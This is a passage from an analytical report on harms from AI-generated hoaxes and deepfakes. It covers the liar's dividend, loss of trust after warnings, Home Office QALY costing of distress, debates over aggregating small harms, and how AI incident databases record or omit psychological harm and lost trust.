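It is also unclear how much the dividend depends on fakes. The false claims worked better than an apology, but Schiff and colleagues describe them only as "at least as effective" as a simple denial. Some of the gain may therefore come from denial alone, which politicians used long before AI. The false claims did not reduce people's trust in the media, although only 23% to 33% of those who saw no claim trusted it.

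A newer experiment, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), did find a liar's dividend for video. The researchers showed 182 people in Germany real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the politicians 4.4 and 4.1 after the false claim, but about 3.0 after the apology. People who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the video was fake.

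However, an apology for being drunk at work is an admission, so a penalty for confessing could explain much of the gap. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only 0.20 of the average 1.22-point difference came from people doubting the video. Without a group that saw no response, they could not tell whether the lie helped or the apology hurt. They also found no direct effect on trust in the media.

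The same lie seems to have failed in Sudan. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, though investigators found it authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's post. About 91% rejected the post and 2% accepted it. Many commenters thought that AI could not yet produce the insider jokes, local slang and overlapping voices in the recording. This was reasonable in 2023, but the argument will protect fewer people from such lies as voice tools improve.

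Mohamed found similar distrust of an actual fake, a 2024 recording that seemed to show Sudan's army chief ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. About 82% of commenters rejected the post and 9% accepted it. Only about a tenth of the doubters' reasons concerned AI, and the most common reason was distrust of the person who posted it. Popular replies are a poor sample of public opinion, but they suggest that people often judge a recording by whose side it helps. Judging this way protected them from Ardol's lie, but it could as easily lead people to reject a real recording of a politician they like.

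### Warnings that lower trust

People can lose trust without encountering a convincing lie. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two online quizzes. One asked which pictures in three pairs were AI-generated, and the other asked where real pictures had been taken. Readers averaged 28% correct answers on the AI quiz and 88% on the other, so those who took the AI quiz learned how easily AI could fool them.

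*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every news outlet and social media platform that the survey covered, typically by about 0.05 standard deviations. Readers' trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which had published nothing false, fell by 0.02 points from an average of 2.91 out of 3.

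Yet these readers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by about 2.5% over the next three days, compared with the other group, and after five months about a third fewer had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues, one of whom works for the newspaper, explain this with a simple model in which AI makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can limit the damage, so it becomes more valuable relative to the alternatives even as readers trust it less. The extra visits came mostly from people who already read the paper heavily. People who don't pay for a newspaper might respond to the same doubts by giving up on news.

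The fall in trust may not last. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no clear effect on concern or trust. The survey was a weak test of trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, since almost everyone who answered gave the paper the highest possible score.

In a small experiment reported in *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), some of the 100 participants watched clearly labelled AI-generated videos, while others watched ordinary ones. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos doubted these authentic videos more and felt less sure of their own judgement. The AI videos were labelled, so the participants' doubt did not come from having been fooled.

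Public education about deepfakes can therefore cause some of the damage it warns of. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) drew this lesson from two survey experiments in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. But the effect depends on what the education consists of. Explaining a particular fake gives people a reason to doubt that fake without giving them a reason to doubt everything, as a general warning does. In Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment, people who saw how the Obama video worked were less uncertain about it than those who saw only a clip.

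### Trust in strangers after a fraud

Most of these experiments measured trust within minutes. Xia (2025), in *Trust No More?*, studied trust over years, using a national survey that followed the same Chinese families from 2012 to 2020. Bai and colleagues give the sample as 21,803 people. Fraud victims had less trust in people in general, most of whom had done nothing wrong. This lasted for up to two years, after which the victims' trust tended to recover.

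This evidence suggests that fraud lowers trust, but the study's design does not establish it. Xia used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of an answer varied with people's circumstances, and adjusted for demographic and economic differences, but this can't remove differences that nobody measured. Analysis published by the World Bank suggests that people in China who had trouble borrowing were more exposed to fraud, partly because they were more impatient and had a greater need to widen their social networks. These people might have trusted others less even without any fraud.

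The recovery makes it less likely that victims were simply suspicious by nature, because their trust should then have stayed low. But a temporary crisis, such as losing a job, could make someone both easier to defraud and less trusting for a year or two. Conversely, if trusting people are easier to cheat, comparing victims with everyone else would understate the loss of trust. More frequent interviews would help show whether trust fell before or after the fraud.

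People may become less trusting without being deceived themselves. In an online experiment in China, *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?* (2026) found that information about other people's untrustworthiness lowered participants' trust in people in general. News of a scam could therefore make readers warier of strangers even if no scammer has ever contacted them.

### When doubt is accurate

A serious objection to counting any of this as harm is that, if fakes have become common, people who trust every call and picture are making a mistake. More doubt brings their beliefs closer to the truth and may also save them money. The people online who questioned the Santa Ana photograph were right, and nobody would have been better off if they had been more trusting.

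Whether doubt helps depends on how much truth people reject along with the lies. A hypothetical family at first rejects 10% of true distress calls and believes 60% of fake ones. A warning might make the family more doubtful of every call, or better at telling true calls from fakes. The table shows made-up figures for both outcomes, with mistakes counted per 100 true calls.

| Family | True calls rejected | Fakes believed | Mistakes if half of all calls are fake | Mistakes if there is one fake per 100 true calls |
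|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 10% | 60% | 70 | 10.6 |
| More doubtful of everything | 30% | 31% | 61 | 30.3 |
| Better at telling them apart | 10% | 20% | 30 | 10.2 |

Indiscriminate doubt reduces the number of mistakes when half of all calls are fake, but nearly triples it when fakes are rare. If rejecting a true call is 100 times as bad as believing a fake, a family that doubts indiscriminately does almost three times as much damage as it did before it became doubtful, even when half the calls are fake. The stakes are much lower for a picture of a celebrity, so general doubt may do very little harm.

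Researchers can measure each change separately with signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying how people tell two things apart. The first measure is discrimination, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of true items that people accept, *F* is the share of false items they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. The imaginary family's *d′* is about 1.0 before the warning. It stays about the same if the family doubts everything, but rises to 2.1 if the family gets better at telling calls apart. The second measure is bias, the average of *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*), which falls as people become more inclined to call everything fake.

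*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) used both measures in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults. Some watched a two-minute video about how AI tools could produce a false news story and a matching picture, some watched a similar video about AI art, and others watched nothing. All then judged whether the events in eight news items had happened. Four items were genuine and four were AI-made fakes.

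People who had seen a video warning about disinformation had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than people who had seen no video, and the increase was similar for true and false items. Both groups were barely better than guessing at telling true items from false ones, with similar discrimination scores of 0.14 and 0.12. The warning seems to have made people more doubtful without making them more accurate.

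The evidence for the increase in doubt is not strong. The 16% figure comes from a calculation that treated each person's eight ratings as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues calculated one bias score per person, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

The same trade-off appears between groups that differ in trust. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South African participants rated news about their country 3.45 on average, on a five-point scale from definitely fake to definitely true, while people from other countries rated it 3.04. The South Africans made smaller errors on true stories and larger ones on fakes.

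Written information and interactive games both seem to help people recognise AI-generated video and audio of politicians, according to a Conway Daily Sun article by one of the researchers involved. A full test would also include genuine recordings, because someone who labels every recording fake would still identify all the deepfakes.

Researchers cannot separate justified caution from excessive doubt just by asking people whether they trust the media. They also need to know how people judge both true and false items, and how common fakes are in the setting being studied. Tulin and colleagues cite estimates that most news people see is accurate. If so, habitually calling news fake causes more mistakes than habitually believing it. They add that more scepticism may be right on some platforms or during a crisis.

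What people do after they become doubtful also matters. A father who doubts a call from his daughter can ring her back, which is cautious, or block her number, which is not. Similarly, the German readers' extra visits to a careful newspaper are hard to describe as damage, even though their survey answers showed a fall in trust. But even when caution is justified, a real caller loses time waiting while her father checks, and the people who made the fake calls are to blame for that loss.

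### Harm without a victim, a date or a single cause

An incident record usually lists who suffered harm, when, and what caused it, but an editor may be unable to fill in any of these when the harm is lost trust. Thousands of German readers each lost a few hundredths of a point of trust in their newspaper, and none of them could be called a victim of the quiz. When the loss does seriously hurt someone, it may be a stranger who makes a true emergency call years later, and the dispatcher may hesitate because of hoaxes that happened on many different dates.

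The cause is just as hard to pin down, because fakes reduce trust together. Suppose a family receives ten real calls and ten fakes, so that a call has a 50% chance of being real. Removing one fake would raise that chance to 10/19, or about 53%. Assessed separately, each fake would therefore account for a loss of less than three percentage points, and the ten losses would add up to about 26 points. But removing all ten would raise the chance to 100%, so together they lower it by 50 points. The removal test can still measure the damage, but only if it removes the whole series of fakes at once.

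Warnings, news coverage and politicians who lie about true recordings can all make people doubt those recordings without any deception by AI. Ardol's false claim depended on people knowing that AI could clone voices, but no AI system made the recording, and no one has shown that one produced his statement. An editor could reasonably decide that this was not an AI incident, even if the lie had worked.

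Repeated surveys measure such gradual changes better. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) recommends repeatedly surveying people in several countries about their trust in AI outputs, and also suggests surveying trust in the media as a whole. But a political scandal could lower trust across a country as easily as AI could, so researchers would need to compare, for example, towns that had a wave of hoaxes with similar towns that did not.

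For emergency calls, they could compare how long police took to reach real incidents before and after the hoaxes. If police took an average of thirty seconds longer across a thousand real calls, with no such change in the other towns, that would be good evidence of harm, even if nobody could say which hoax had caused the delay or which callers would otherwise have had help sooner.

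## Putting a number on distress

A police log might show that a hoax took up forty hours of officers' time, and a survey might show that it gave 3,000 people two bad days. Hours and bad days can't be added together, so an assessor who wants a single total has to convert both into a common unit, usually money. British officials have put a monetary value on the emotional effects of crime since 2000, and an assessor could use similar methods for a hoax.

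### The Home Office formula

The main method uses the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) gives the example of two people who each gain a year of life at half of full quality, which adds up to one QALY. Losses work the same way, so a person who spends six months at 80% of full quality loses 0.1 QALYs.

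The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, applies this to crime. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, calculate the average cost of each type of harm as

*L* × *Q* × *D* × *V*

where *L* is the share of victims who suffer the harm, *Q* is the fraction of full quality of life they lose, *D* is how many years the harm lasts and *V* is the money value of a QALY. They then add up the results for all the harms that a crime causes.

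*Estimating the intangible victim costs of violent crime* (Dolan, Loomes and colleagues, 2005) first adapted QALYs to crime. Before that, Home Office researchers had asked victims how much money would compensate them. Haslam and colleagues think those answers may be biased, because victims can't accurately put a price on long-term emotional effects. Under the newer method, victims only report which harms they suffered, and researchers take the severity and duration of those harms from other studies.

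Haslam and colleagues used the following figures for fraud in 2019–20. The last column is the cost per affected person multiplied by the share of victims affected.

| Harm | Share of fraud victims | Quality of life lost | Duration | Cost per affected person | Average per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 7% | 3.0% | 15 months | £2,620 | £183 |
| Depression | 4% | 14.5% | 2 months | £1,700 | £68 |
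| Anxiety or panic attacks | 8% | 13.3% | 2 months | £1,550 | £124 |

The averages add up to £375, slightly above the published total of £360, presumably because the published shares are rounded. Fear is the mildest of the three harms but makes up about half the total, because Haslam and colleagues assume it lasts for 15 months. If it lasted for two months, like the others, the total would fall to about £217.

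*Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026) gives a newer and higher estimate of £613 in emotional harm per fraud against an individual, or £1.9 billion in total. The average financial loss was £1,008. The value used for a QALY was the same, so the increase probably comes mostly from more victims reporting fear, depression or anxiety. The estimated cost of health care, which also depends on the share of victims reporting these effects, doubled from £140 to £279 per fraud.

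Both estimates count only these three emotional harms. They omit shame, although it is one of the main effects victims describe in interviews. Haslam and colleagues also leave out shock, partly because they expect it to be mild and brief. Omitting shock matters little for fraud, but a hoax that shocked a whole town for an evening would count as harmless under this method.

The £613 also can't be applied directly to hoaxes because it is an average over all frauds, including thefts from bank accounts where nobody deceived the account holder, and it includes distress about the lost money.

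### What a QALY is worth

The official British value is £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, though Cornwell and Watkins describe it as being in 2022 prices. A Treasury minister, Lord Livermore, confirmed the official value in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), and both of the Home Office's 2026 reports still use £70,000. The figure would be higher today if fully adjusted for inflation.

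A second official figure is much lower. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, has used a standard limit of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026. That limit is for deciding whether a new medicine is good value, whereas the £70,000 figure is meant to reflect how much people value health. The £70,000 figure is therefore better for estimating how bad a hoax was, but an assessor who used £35,000 would halve every result.

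The £70,000 figure comes from surveys that ask people to value different health outcomes. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising policies, uses the figure as an example of the stated preference method, then warns that this method can be unreliable because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has brought together a group to consider whether new research should replace the current values.

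An error in this price affects some comparisons more than others. If the true value were £50,000, the estimated cost of distress would be too high by the same proportion for every hoax, so a hoax that seemed twice as distressing as another would still seem so. But distress would look too large next to stolen money or police wages, which don't depend on the value of a QALY.

### Wellbeing valuation

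Researchers can do wellbeing valuation without a list of harms. They ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, typically on a scale from 0 to 10, and look for statistical differences between people who have had some experience and similar people who haven't. As HM Treasury explains, the researchers do not ask anyone how much the experience affected their satisfaction.

Analysts can then compare the difference with the effect of income. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fraud victims rate their lives 0.1 points lower than similar people, and that an extra £2,000 a year raises a person's rating by 0.1 points. The estimated cost of the fraud is then £2,000 a year, because that much extra income would offset the fall in satisfaction. The Treasury also publishes a standard value for a WELLBY, its term for a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year.

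In 2021, the consumer group Which? and the consultancy Simetrica-Jacobs used wellbeing valuation to study scams. BBC News' *Scams* reports that their data included 17,000 responses to the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Which?'s *Scams and Subjective Wellbeing* found that scam victims were less satisfied with their lives, less happy and more anxious. Which?'s *Scams impact on victims' wellbeing amounts to £9.3bn* puts the average wellbeing loss at £2,509 a year for each victim, and £3,684 for victims of online fraud. The typical financial loss was £600. Multiplying £2,509 by 3.7 million fraud incidents in 2019–20 gave the total of £9.3 billion.

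Haslam and colleagues studied the same crime in the same year and put its emotional cost at £360 per fraud, or about £1.3 billion in total. The Which? figure is seven times as high.

Much of the gap probably comes from which victims each method counts. At most 19% of fraud victims reported fear, depression or anxiety, so the Home Office method gives at least four-fifths of victims an emotional cost of zero. Wellbeing valuation includes small falls in satisfaction among all victims, whatever the cause, so it can include shame, but also the effect of having less money and any unhappiness that came before the fraud.

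Which? also multiplied its estimate of the loss per victim by the number of incidents, so its £9.3 billion total counts a person defrauded twice in a year as two people. For these reasons, the Which? total is probably too high. The Home Office total is probably too low, because it leaves out shame and milder distress. Neither method measures how much of the distress came from the lie.

### Fear among people who were never victims

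Most people who believe a hoax about a gunman or a snake are not victims of theft or attack. Research on the fear of crime is a closer precedent, because it tries to estimate the cost of worry among people who may never experience a crime.

Dolan and Peasgood (2007), in *Estimating the Economic and Social Costs of the Fear of Crime*, extended the earlier QALY method to this worry. They separated losses of health from losses through changes in people's behaviour and in how they see society. After a hoax, for example, a parent might change their behaviour by keeping a child indoors, and a neighbour might see society differently and stop believing police warnings. Dolan and Peasgood discussed ways to value both kinds of change, but they put a provisional price only on the losses of health.

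Official estimates have not gone much further. *The economic and social costs of crime* (Heeks, Reed and colleagues, 2018) covered the fear of crime in an annex, using both QALYs and people's willingness to pay to avoid it. Haslam and colleagues' newer report does not estimate the cost of fear to victims' families, for lack of evidence. It also leaves out many everyday precautions, such as taking a taxi home to avoid being attacked.

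Some fear of crime is justified by real danger, so only the worry that comes from overestimating the danger would count as false-belief harm, while all of the fear caused by a made-up report of a gunman would count.

### An invented hoax

The following example shows how the QALY method would work for a hoax. All the inputs except the value of a QALY are assumptions, and they do not describe Santa Ana or any other real case.

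Suppose 3,000 people believe a hoax, and each loses 0.2 of full quality of life for two days. This loss is larger than the 13.3% the Home Office uses for anxiety or panic attacks, but much shorter. The total is 3,000 × 0.2 × 2/365, or about 3.3 QALYs. If 60 of these people (2%) stay unwell and lose 0.1 of full quality of life for six months, that adds 60 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 3 QALYs.

At £70,000 per QALY, the 6.3 QALYs are worth about £440,000, or £147 for each believer. At that rate, a hoax would need about 6.8 million believers to do £1 billion of harm. Some AI laws set thresholds of about that size, in dollars. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

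| Assumptions | QALYs lost | Total cost | Cost per believer | Believers needed for £1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.3 | £440,000 | £147 | 6.8 million |
| Nobody stays unwell | 3.3 | £230,000 | £77 | 13 million |
| 60 people stay unwell for two months, not six | 4.3 | £300,000 | £100 | 10 million |
| 300 people stay unwell, not 60 | 18.3 | £1.28 million | £427 | 2.3 million |
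| Initial fear lasts two hours, not two days | 3.1 | £220,000 | £73 | 13.7 million |
| Initial fear lasts two hours and nobody stays unwell | 0.14 | £9,600 | £3.20 | 313 million |

In the original example, the 2% who stay unwell account for almost half of the harm. If the initial fear lasts only two hours, they account for 96% of it. Most people seem to recover from a false alarm within hours or days, so the result depends heavily on how many stay unwell.

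That number is also hard to measure. In the Madrid survey, about 20% of people who had experienced no fraud had a likely mental disorder. Suppose the rate is the same among people who never heard of the hoax, and that the hoax raises it to 22% among those who believed it. Even if researchers surveyed all 3,000 believers and 3,000 similar people who hadn't heard of the hoax, they could easily miss the effect, because the margin of error on the difference would be about two percentage points, as large as the effect. They would have a better chance if they had also surveyed the same people before the hoax.

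How long the harm lasts is just as important. In their Home Office estimates, Haslam and colleagues assume that anxiety lasts two months after a non-violent crime, including fraud, but three years after a violent one. They therefore put the cost per anxious victim at £1,550 for non-violent crime and £27,520 for violent crime. A fake kidnapping call involves no violence, but the person who answers believes that someone is about to kill a relative. Nobody has good evidence on which duration fits such calls better, and the choice changes the cost of each case of anxiety almost eighteenfold.

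The method also puts a very low value on short, intense distress. Suppose a woman spends an hour believing that her mother is about to be murdered, then recovers fully as soon as it ends. Even if that hour is as bad as being dead, the formula gives a cost of only £8, because an hour is 1/8,760 of a year. Some QALY scales include states worse than death, which would raise the figure, but probably not to what most people would pay to avoid such an hour.

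An assessor could instead ask people how much they would pay to avoid a particular hoax. Their answers could reflect how bad an hour of terror is without multiplying its severity by a tiny fraction of a year. But this is another stated preference method, and people who don't actually have to pay may name any sum.

### Exaggeration and double counting

Distress is subjective and people may exaggerate it, which would inflate all these estimates. General health questions that don't mention the hoax, like those in the fraud surveys, reduce this problem. Shame may also lead some people to understate their distress.

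Estimates of tangible losses have similar problems. Haslam and colleagues rely on crime victims to value their stolen property, and warn that people may give the original price or the cost of a replacement, which is probably too high for used goods. Officials still use these answers to estimate the cost of burglary. However, a researcher can check the price of a stolen bicycle against a receipt, but has no equivalent way to check how frightened someone was.

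Another objection is that the same harm may be counted twice. Distress makes people less productive, and the Home Office counts the lost work separately. Haslam and colleagues estimate that the average fraud costs 12.4 hours of work. Time off accounts for 6.3 of these hours, and the other 6.1 come from assuming that a victim's productivity falls by the same percentage as their quality of life. If the people who judged the severity of anxiety were already thinking of its effects on work, adding those hours counts the effects again. Haslam and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found any such overlap negligible.

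Much of the cost of reacting to a hoax falls on people other than those it frightened. The wages of officers searching for a snake are separate from residents' fear, so it is reasonable to add the two. Double counting is more likely with wellbeing valuation. If a hoax closes a school and a parent loses a day's pay, the lost pay may lower the parent's life satisfaction. An assessor who then adds the pay to the value of the fall in satisfaction counts the pay twice. For the same reason, it would be wrong to add the whole £2,509 in the Which? study to the money that victims lost.

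### Whether many small fears add up

Even if every input were correct, some philosophers would object to adding up harms across people. Haslam and colleagues value the life lost in an average homicide at about £2.25 million. In the invented hoax, a person who is frightened for two days and then recovers accounts for £77 of harm. On these figures, frightening about 29,000 people for two days is as bad as killing one person.

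T. M. Scanlon argued against this kind of reasoning in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagined a man called Jones, trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station. Jones is receiving extremely painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought they should free him at once, however many millions are watching. On his view, people must be able to justify their actions to each person affected, and no single viewer's complaint comes close to Jones's.

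Scanlon thought that numbers could still matter when the harms on each side are equally serious, and perhaps when the lesser harm is serious enough, such as blindness compared with death. Two days of fear would probably not be serious enough.

Alastair Norcross defended adding up small harms in *Comparing Harms* (1997), arguing that enough mild headaches could be worse than one death. He used speed limits as an example. A lower limit on American roads would save lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience to a great many drivers. Yet most people don't think governments are obliged to lower it, so they seem to accept that many small inconveniences can outweigh some deaths.

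Another argument starts from the claim that one death is less bad than a thousand people losing both legs, which is less bad than a million people losing one leg, and so on through milder and milder injuries. If each step is right, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, some enormous number of headaches is worse than a death. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject one of the steps or deny that the comparisons carry over. Both are awkward, though some philosophers find them easier to accept than the conclusion.

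A follower of Scanlon could still allow an assessor to add up the fear from a hoax. Scanlon asked what people owe to one another, while an assessor may only want to know whether one hoax did more harm than another. A hoax that frightens 10,000 people for an evening is surely worse than one that frightens ten people equally badly. The dispute over adding up harms matters more when a regulator uses the total to decide between preventing hoaxes and preventing deaths.

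The problem of adding up small harms also arises with money. Many of the frauds in Cornwell and Watkins' £3.2 billion total were small, and few people object to adding them up. One difference is that money can be pooled. If a million people each give up £1, the total could pay for treatment that saves someone's life, whereas a million people who each avoid a minute of fear can't combine those minutes to help anyone else. Adding up small losses of money is therefore easier to defend than adding up small amounts of fear.

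An assessor can publish a useful estimate without settling the dispute. In the invented hoax, brief fear accounts for £230,000 and lasting illness for £210,000. If the assessor reports the two figures separately, with the number of people each covers, readers who reject the first can still use the second.

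## How AI incident databases record fear, distress and lost trust

To put a value on the distress from a hoax, an assessor needs to know how many people it frightened, how badly and for how long. This information can be lost at any of four stages before it reaches the statistics of an AI incident database, which seems the natural place to look for it. A reporter writes about the hoax, an editor decides whether it belongs in the database, someone labels the harm and scores its severity, and an analyst adds up the results.

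### From the news to the database

Most incident records start as news reports. Anyone can nominate a case for the AI Incident Database, and its editors also search for cases themselves. The editors work from public reports, mainly news. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, noted that over 99% of these reports were in English and thought the database probably overrepresented newsworthy harms. Both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that has classified many of the database's incidents.

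A record can hardly include fear that no reporter wrote about. The articles by Virata and KABC on the Santa Ana hoax quoted no frightened residents, so anyone classifying the hoax from them would have good evidence of wasted police time and almost none of distress.

Someone then has to decide whether the event was a harm caused by AI. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* describes CSET's four-part test, which requires that an entity experienced a harm, or a risk of one, directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. The link is direct only if the harm would not have happened had the AI been absent or behaved differently. Not every incident in the database meets the test.

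This resembles the removal test for false-belief harm, except that it removes the AI instead of the belief, and the two can give different results. In a swatting, the family's fear depends on the dispatcher's false belief but may not depend on the caller's synthetic voice, since an ordinary voice might have worked as well. An annotator could reasonably decide that this was not an AI harm, and the count would then leave out the family's fear.

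The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) instead separates incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which involve potential harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists psychological harm alongside physical and economic harm, so in principle fear alone can make an event an incident. An earlier OECD paper gives examples of psychological harm.

In practice, these databases record fear only if someone reports it. The fake pictures of Jackie Chan's death probably upset some of his fans until they learned he was alive. If an article had quoted one of them, the OECD's monitor might have classed the pictures as an incident instead of a hazard.

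### A harm label that disappeared and returned

CSET created its first taxonomy for the AI Incident Database in 2021, and its annotators applied it to 100 incidents. The database's *CSETv0* lists 18 of them under psychological harm, about as many as under harm to physical health or safety (17) and more than under financial harm (12). Annotators could choose several types of harm for one incident. They also included harm that had nearly happened, so some of the 18 incidents may not have distressed anyone.

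The second edition, in 2023, dropped the label. Hoffmann and Frase divided harm into tangible and intangible, and gave psychological harm as an example of the intangible kind. Yet annotators using the new taxonomy record only three types of intangible harm:

- detrimental content, such as misinformation or hate speech
- differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, such as race
- harm to civil liberties, civil rights, human rights or democratic norms

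The threshold for tangible harm is very low, since even scraped skin counts as an injury. If AI had generated the Twin Falls call, a student who grazed a knee while running to hide would have suffered a recorded type of harm, but one who spent an hour in a bathroom expecting to be shot would not have.

Hoffmann and Frase gave three reasons for choosing those types: they occur fairly often in the database, they interest researchers and policymakers, and annotators can judge with enough certainty whether they occurred. Frequency does little to explain why psychological harm is missing, because annotators had found it in 18 of the first 100 incidents. The difficulty of judging whether it occurred is a more convincing explanation.

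CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than tangible ones. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball during a match in October 2020. Some people might call this a disappointment for the fans, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Hoffmann and Frase also imagined a child watching a violent video. An observer might see the child cry, but the child could be just as upset without crying, and the distress would be much harder to verify afterwards than a broken arm.

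This is a reasonable defence of leaving psychological harm out, since reliable data on a few harms may be more useful than unreliable data on many. Hoffmann and Frase also said that future editions might add it. But the football example is unusually difficult because annotators had to imagine how people felt. They would have to imagine much less if they read the messages that students sent from the bathrooms in Twin Falls. CSET could have kept the label for reports that contain evidence of distress and told annotators not to guess in other cases.

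An annotator would probably record a hoax photograph as detrimental content because it is misinformation. That label describes the message rather than its effect on people, so a fake photograph of a snake could receive it whether the picture frightened a whole neighbourhood or fooled nobody.

Other researchers then repeated this omission. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described a tool that uses a large language model to classify every incident in the database. The tool scored ten types of harm based on CSET's taxonomy, including physical harm, financial loss, toxic or malicious content and harm to democratic norms, but none of the ten was psychological.

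The tool became the AI Incident Tracker, part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative. According to the Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. The scale has since grown to 13 types of harm. The current version of the Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* adds Psychological Harm, Epistemic Harm, and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse. A loss of trust in true information would presumably go under Epistemic Harm, meaning harm related to knowledge.

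### When each incident gets one label

Distress can go unrecorded even when a taxonomy has a label for it, if each incident gets only one label. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. They gave each incident at most one code for harm to a child or small group, and one for harm to the wider population. They coded 409 incidents as psychological harm to individuals, but none of these as "anxiety / distress".

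The researchers also had a code for "emotional distress", defined as acute distress, anxiety or trauma, and gave it to 36 incidents. The two codes mean nearly the same thing, and the coders seem to have used only this one, which would explain the zero. The larger psychological groups were compulsive use (79 incidents), self-harm (69), worsening health (66) and exposure to toxic content (62).

Emotional distress was therefore the chosen individual harm in 2.7% of the incidents, but it may also have occurred in others. In 2025 an AI weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm to the student as a loss of rights and freedoms, and the harm to the wider population as an erosion of due process. They said they had not coded it as physical harm because nobody was injured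 and the main harm was the loss of liberty.

That is a sensible choice if only one is allowed, but neither code shows how frightening it must be to face armed officers who think you have a gun. That fear is also false-belief harm, although nobody lied. The officers came because of a false report of a gun, and if everyone had known it was a bag of chips, nobody would have been handcuffed or frightened.

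The same thing happens in the other two cases that Jiao and colleagues examine in detail. In one, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school, and the researchers coded the individual harm as sexualization. In the other, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot, and they coded it as loss of life. All three cases almost certainly involved serious distress, yet none has a psychological code. The 409 incidents are therefore those in which the coders chose psychological harm over everything else, and many more children may have suffered it.

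The researchers recorded lost trust even less often. They had a population-level code for "erosion of trust in public information" but applied it to no incident, though they placed 24 in the broader misinformation category. An article about one event is unlikely to show that the public's trust has fallen. Even when an article suggests this, the coder may choose another harm to the population.

The study builds on *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), in which Li, Bickersteth and colleagues mapped real incidents by what harm occurred, who suffered it and how it arose. They observe that existing taxonomies broadly agree on the main areas of risk, including both psychological and physical well-being. Recording who suffered the harm would be particularly useful for swatting, where the person deceived is not the one in danger. Jiao and colleagues did not record this in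 detail but recommend that later studies do.

### What people write on Reddit

Researchers can avoid relying on reporters by reading what people write about themselves. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about harm from AI, and built a taxonomy from what the posts described. About 14% of the posts fell under psychological distress and emotional harm.

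Very few of the 82,024 posts in this category seem to express fear of a hoax. Half expressed anxiety about AI itself, such as fear that it would take people's jobs or threaten humanity. Others described dependence on chatbots or grief at losing an AI companion after a software update. Some of the fears may prove exaggerated, but the writers were mostly worrying about the future rather than an invented event. Deepfakes had their own category, with 14,929 posts, mainly about sexual images made without consent.

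The method would also miss many people whom a hoax frightened, because the researchers excluded posts that didn't mention an AI tool. A student hiding after a hoax call about a gunman would have no reason to mention an AI tool, even if the caller had used a synthetic voice.

The 14% is not comparable with the 2.7% in the study of children, so the gap does not show that news reports miss four-fifths of all distress. Jiao and colleagues counted events, while Rowe and colleagues counted posts, and a single event can lead to thousands of posts. Each Reddit post could also have several labels, so a post labelled with another harm could still count as distress. The two groups also differ, since Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, but mostly not children.

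Rowe and colleagues included speculation about possible AI harms only if the writer expressed something like anxiety or dread, which also raised the share of posts about distress. In a check of 50 posts that the model had accepted, about 30% were not about AI harm.

The table shows where distress and lost trust would go in each classification. Some of the entries for lost trust are only the closest available category.

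| Classification | Distress | Lost trust | Harm labels per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | Psychological harm | Harm to social or political systems | Several |
| CSET, second edition | No label | Harm to democratic norms | Several |
| MIT tracker, original ten types | No label | Harm to democratic norms | Several |
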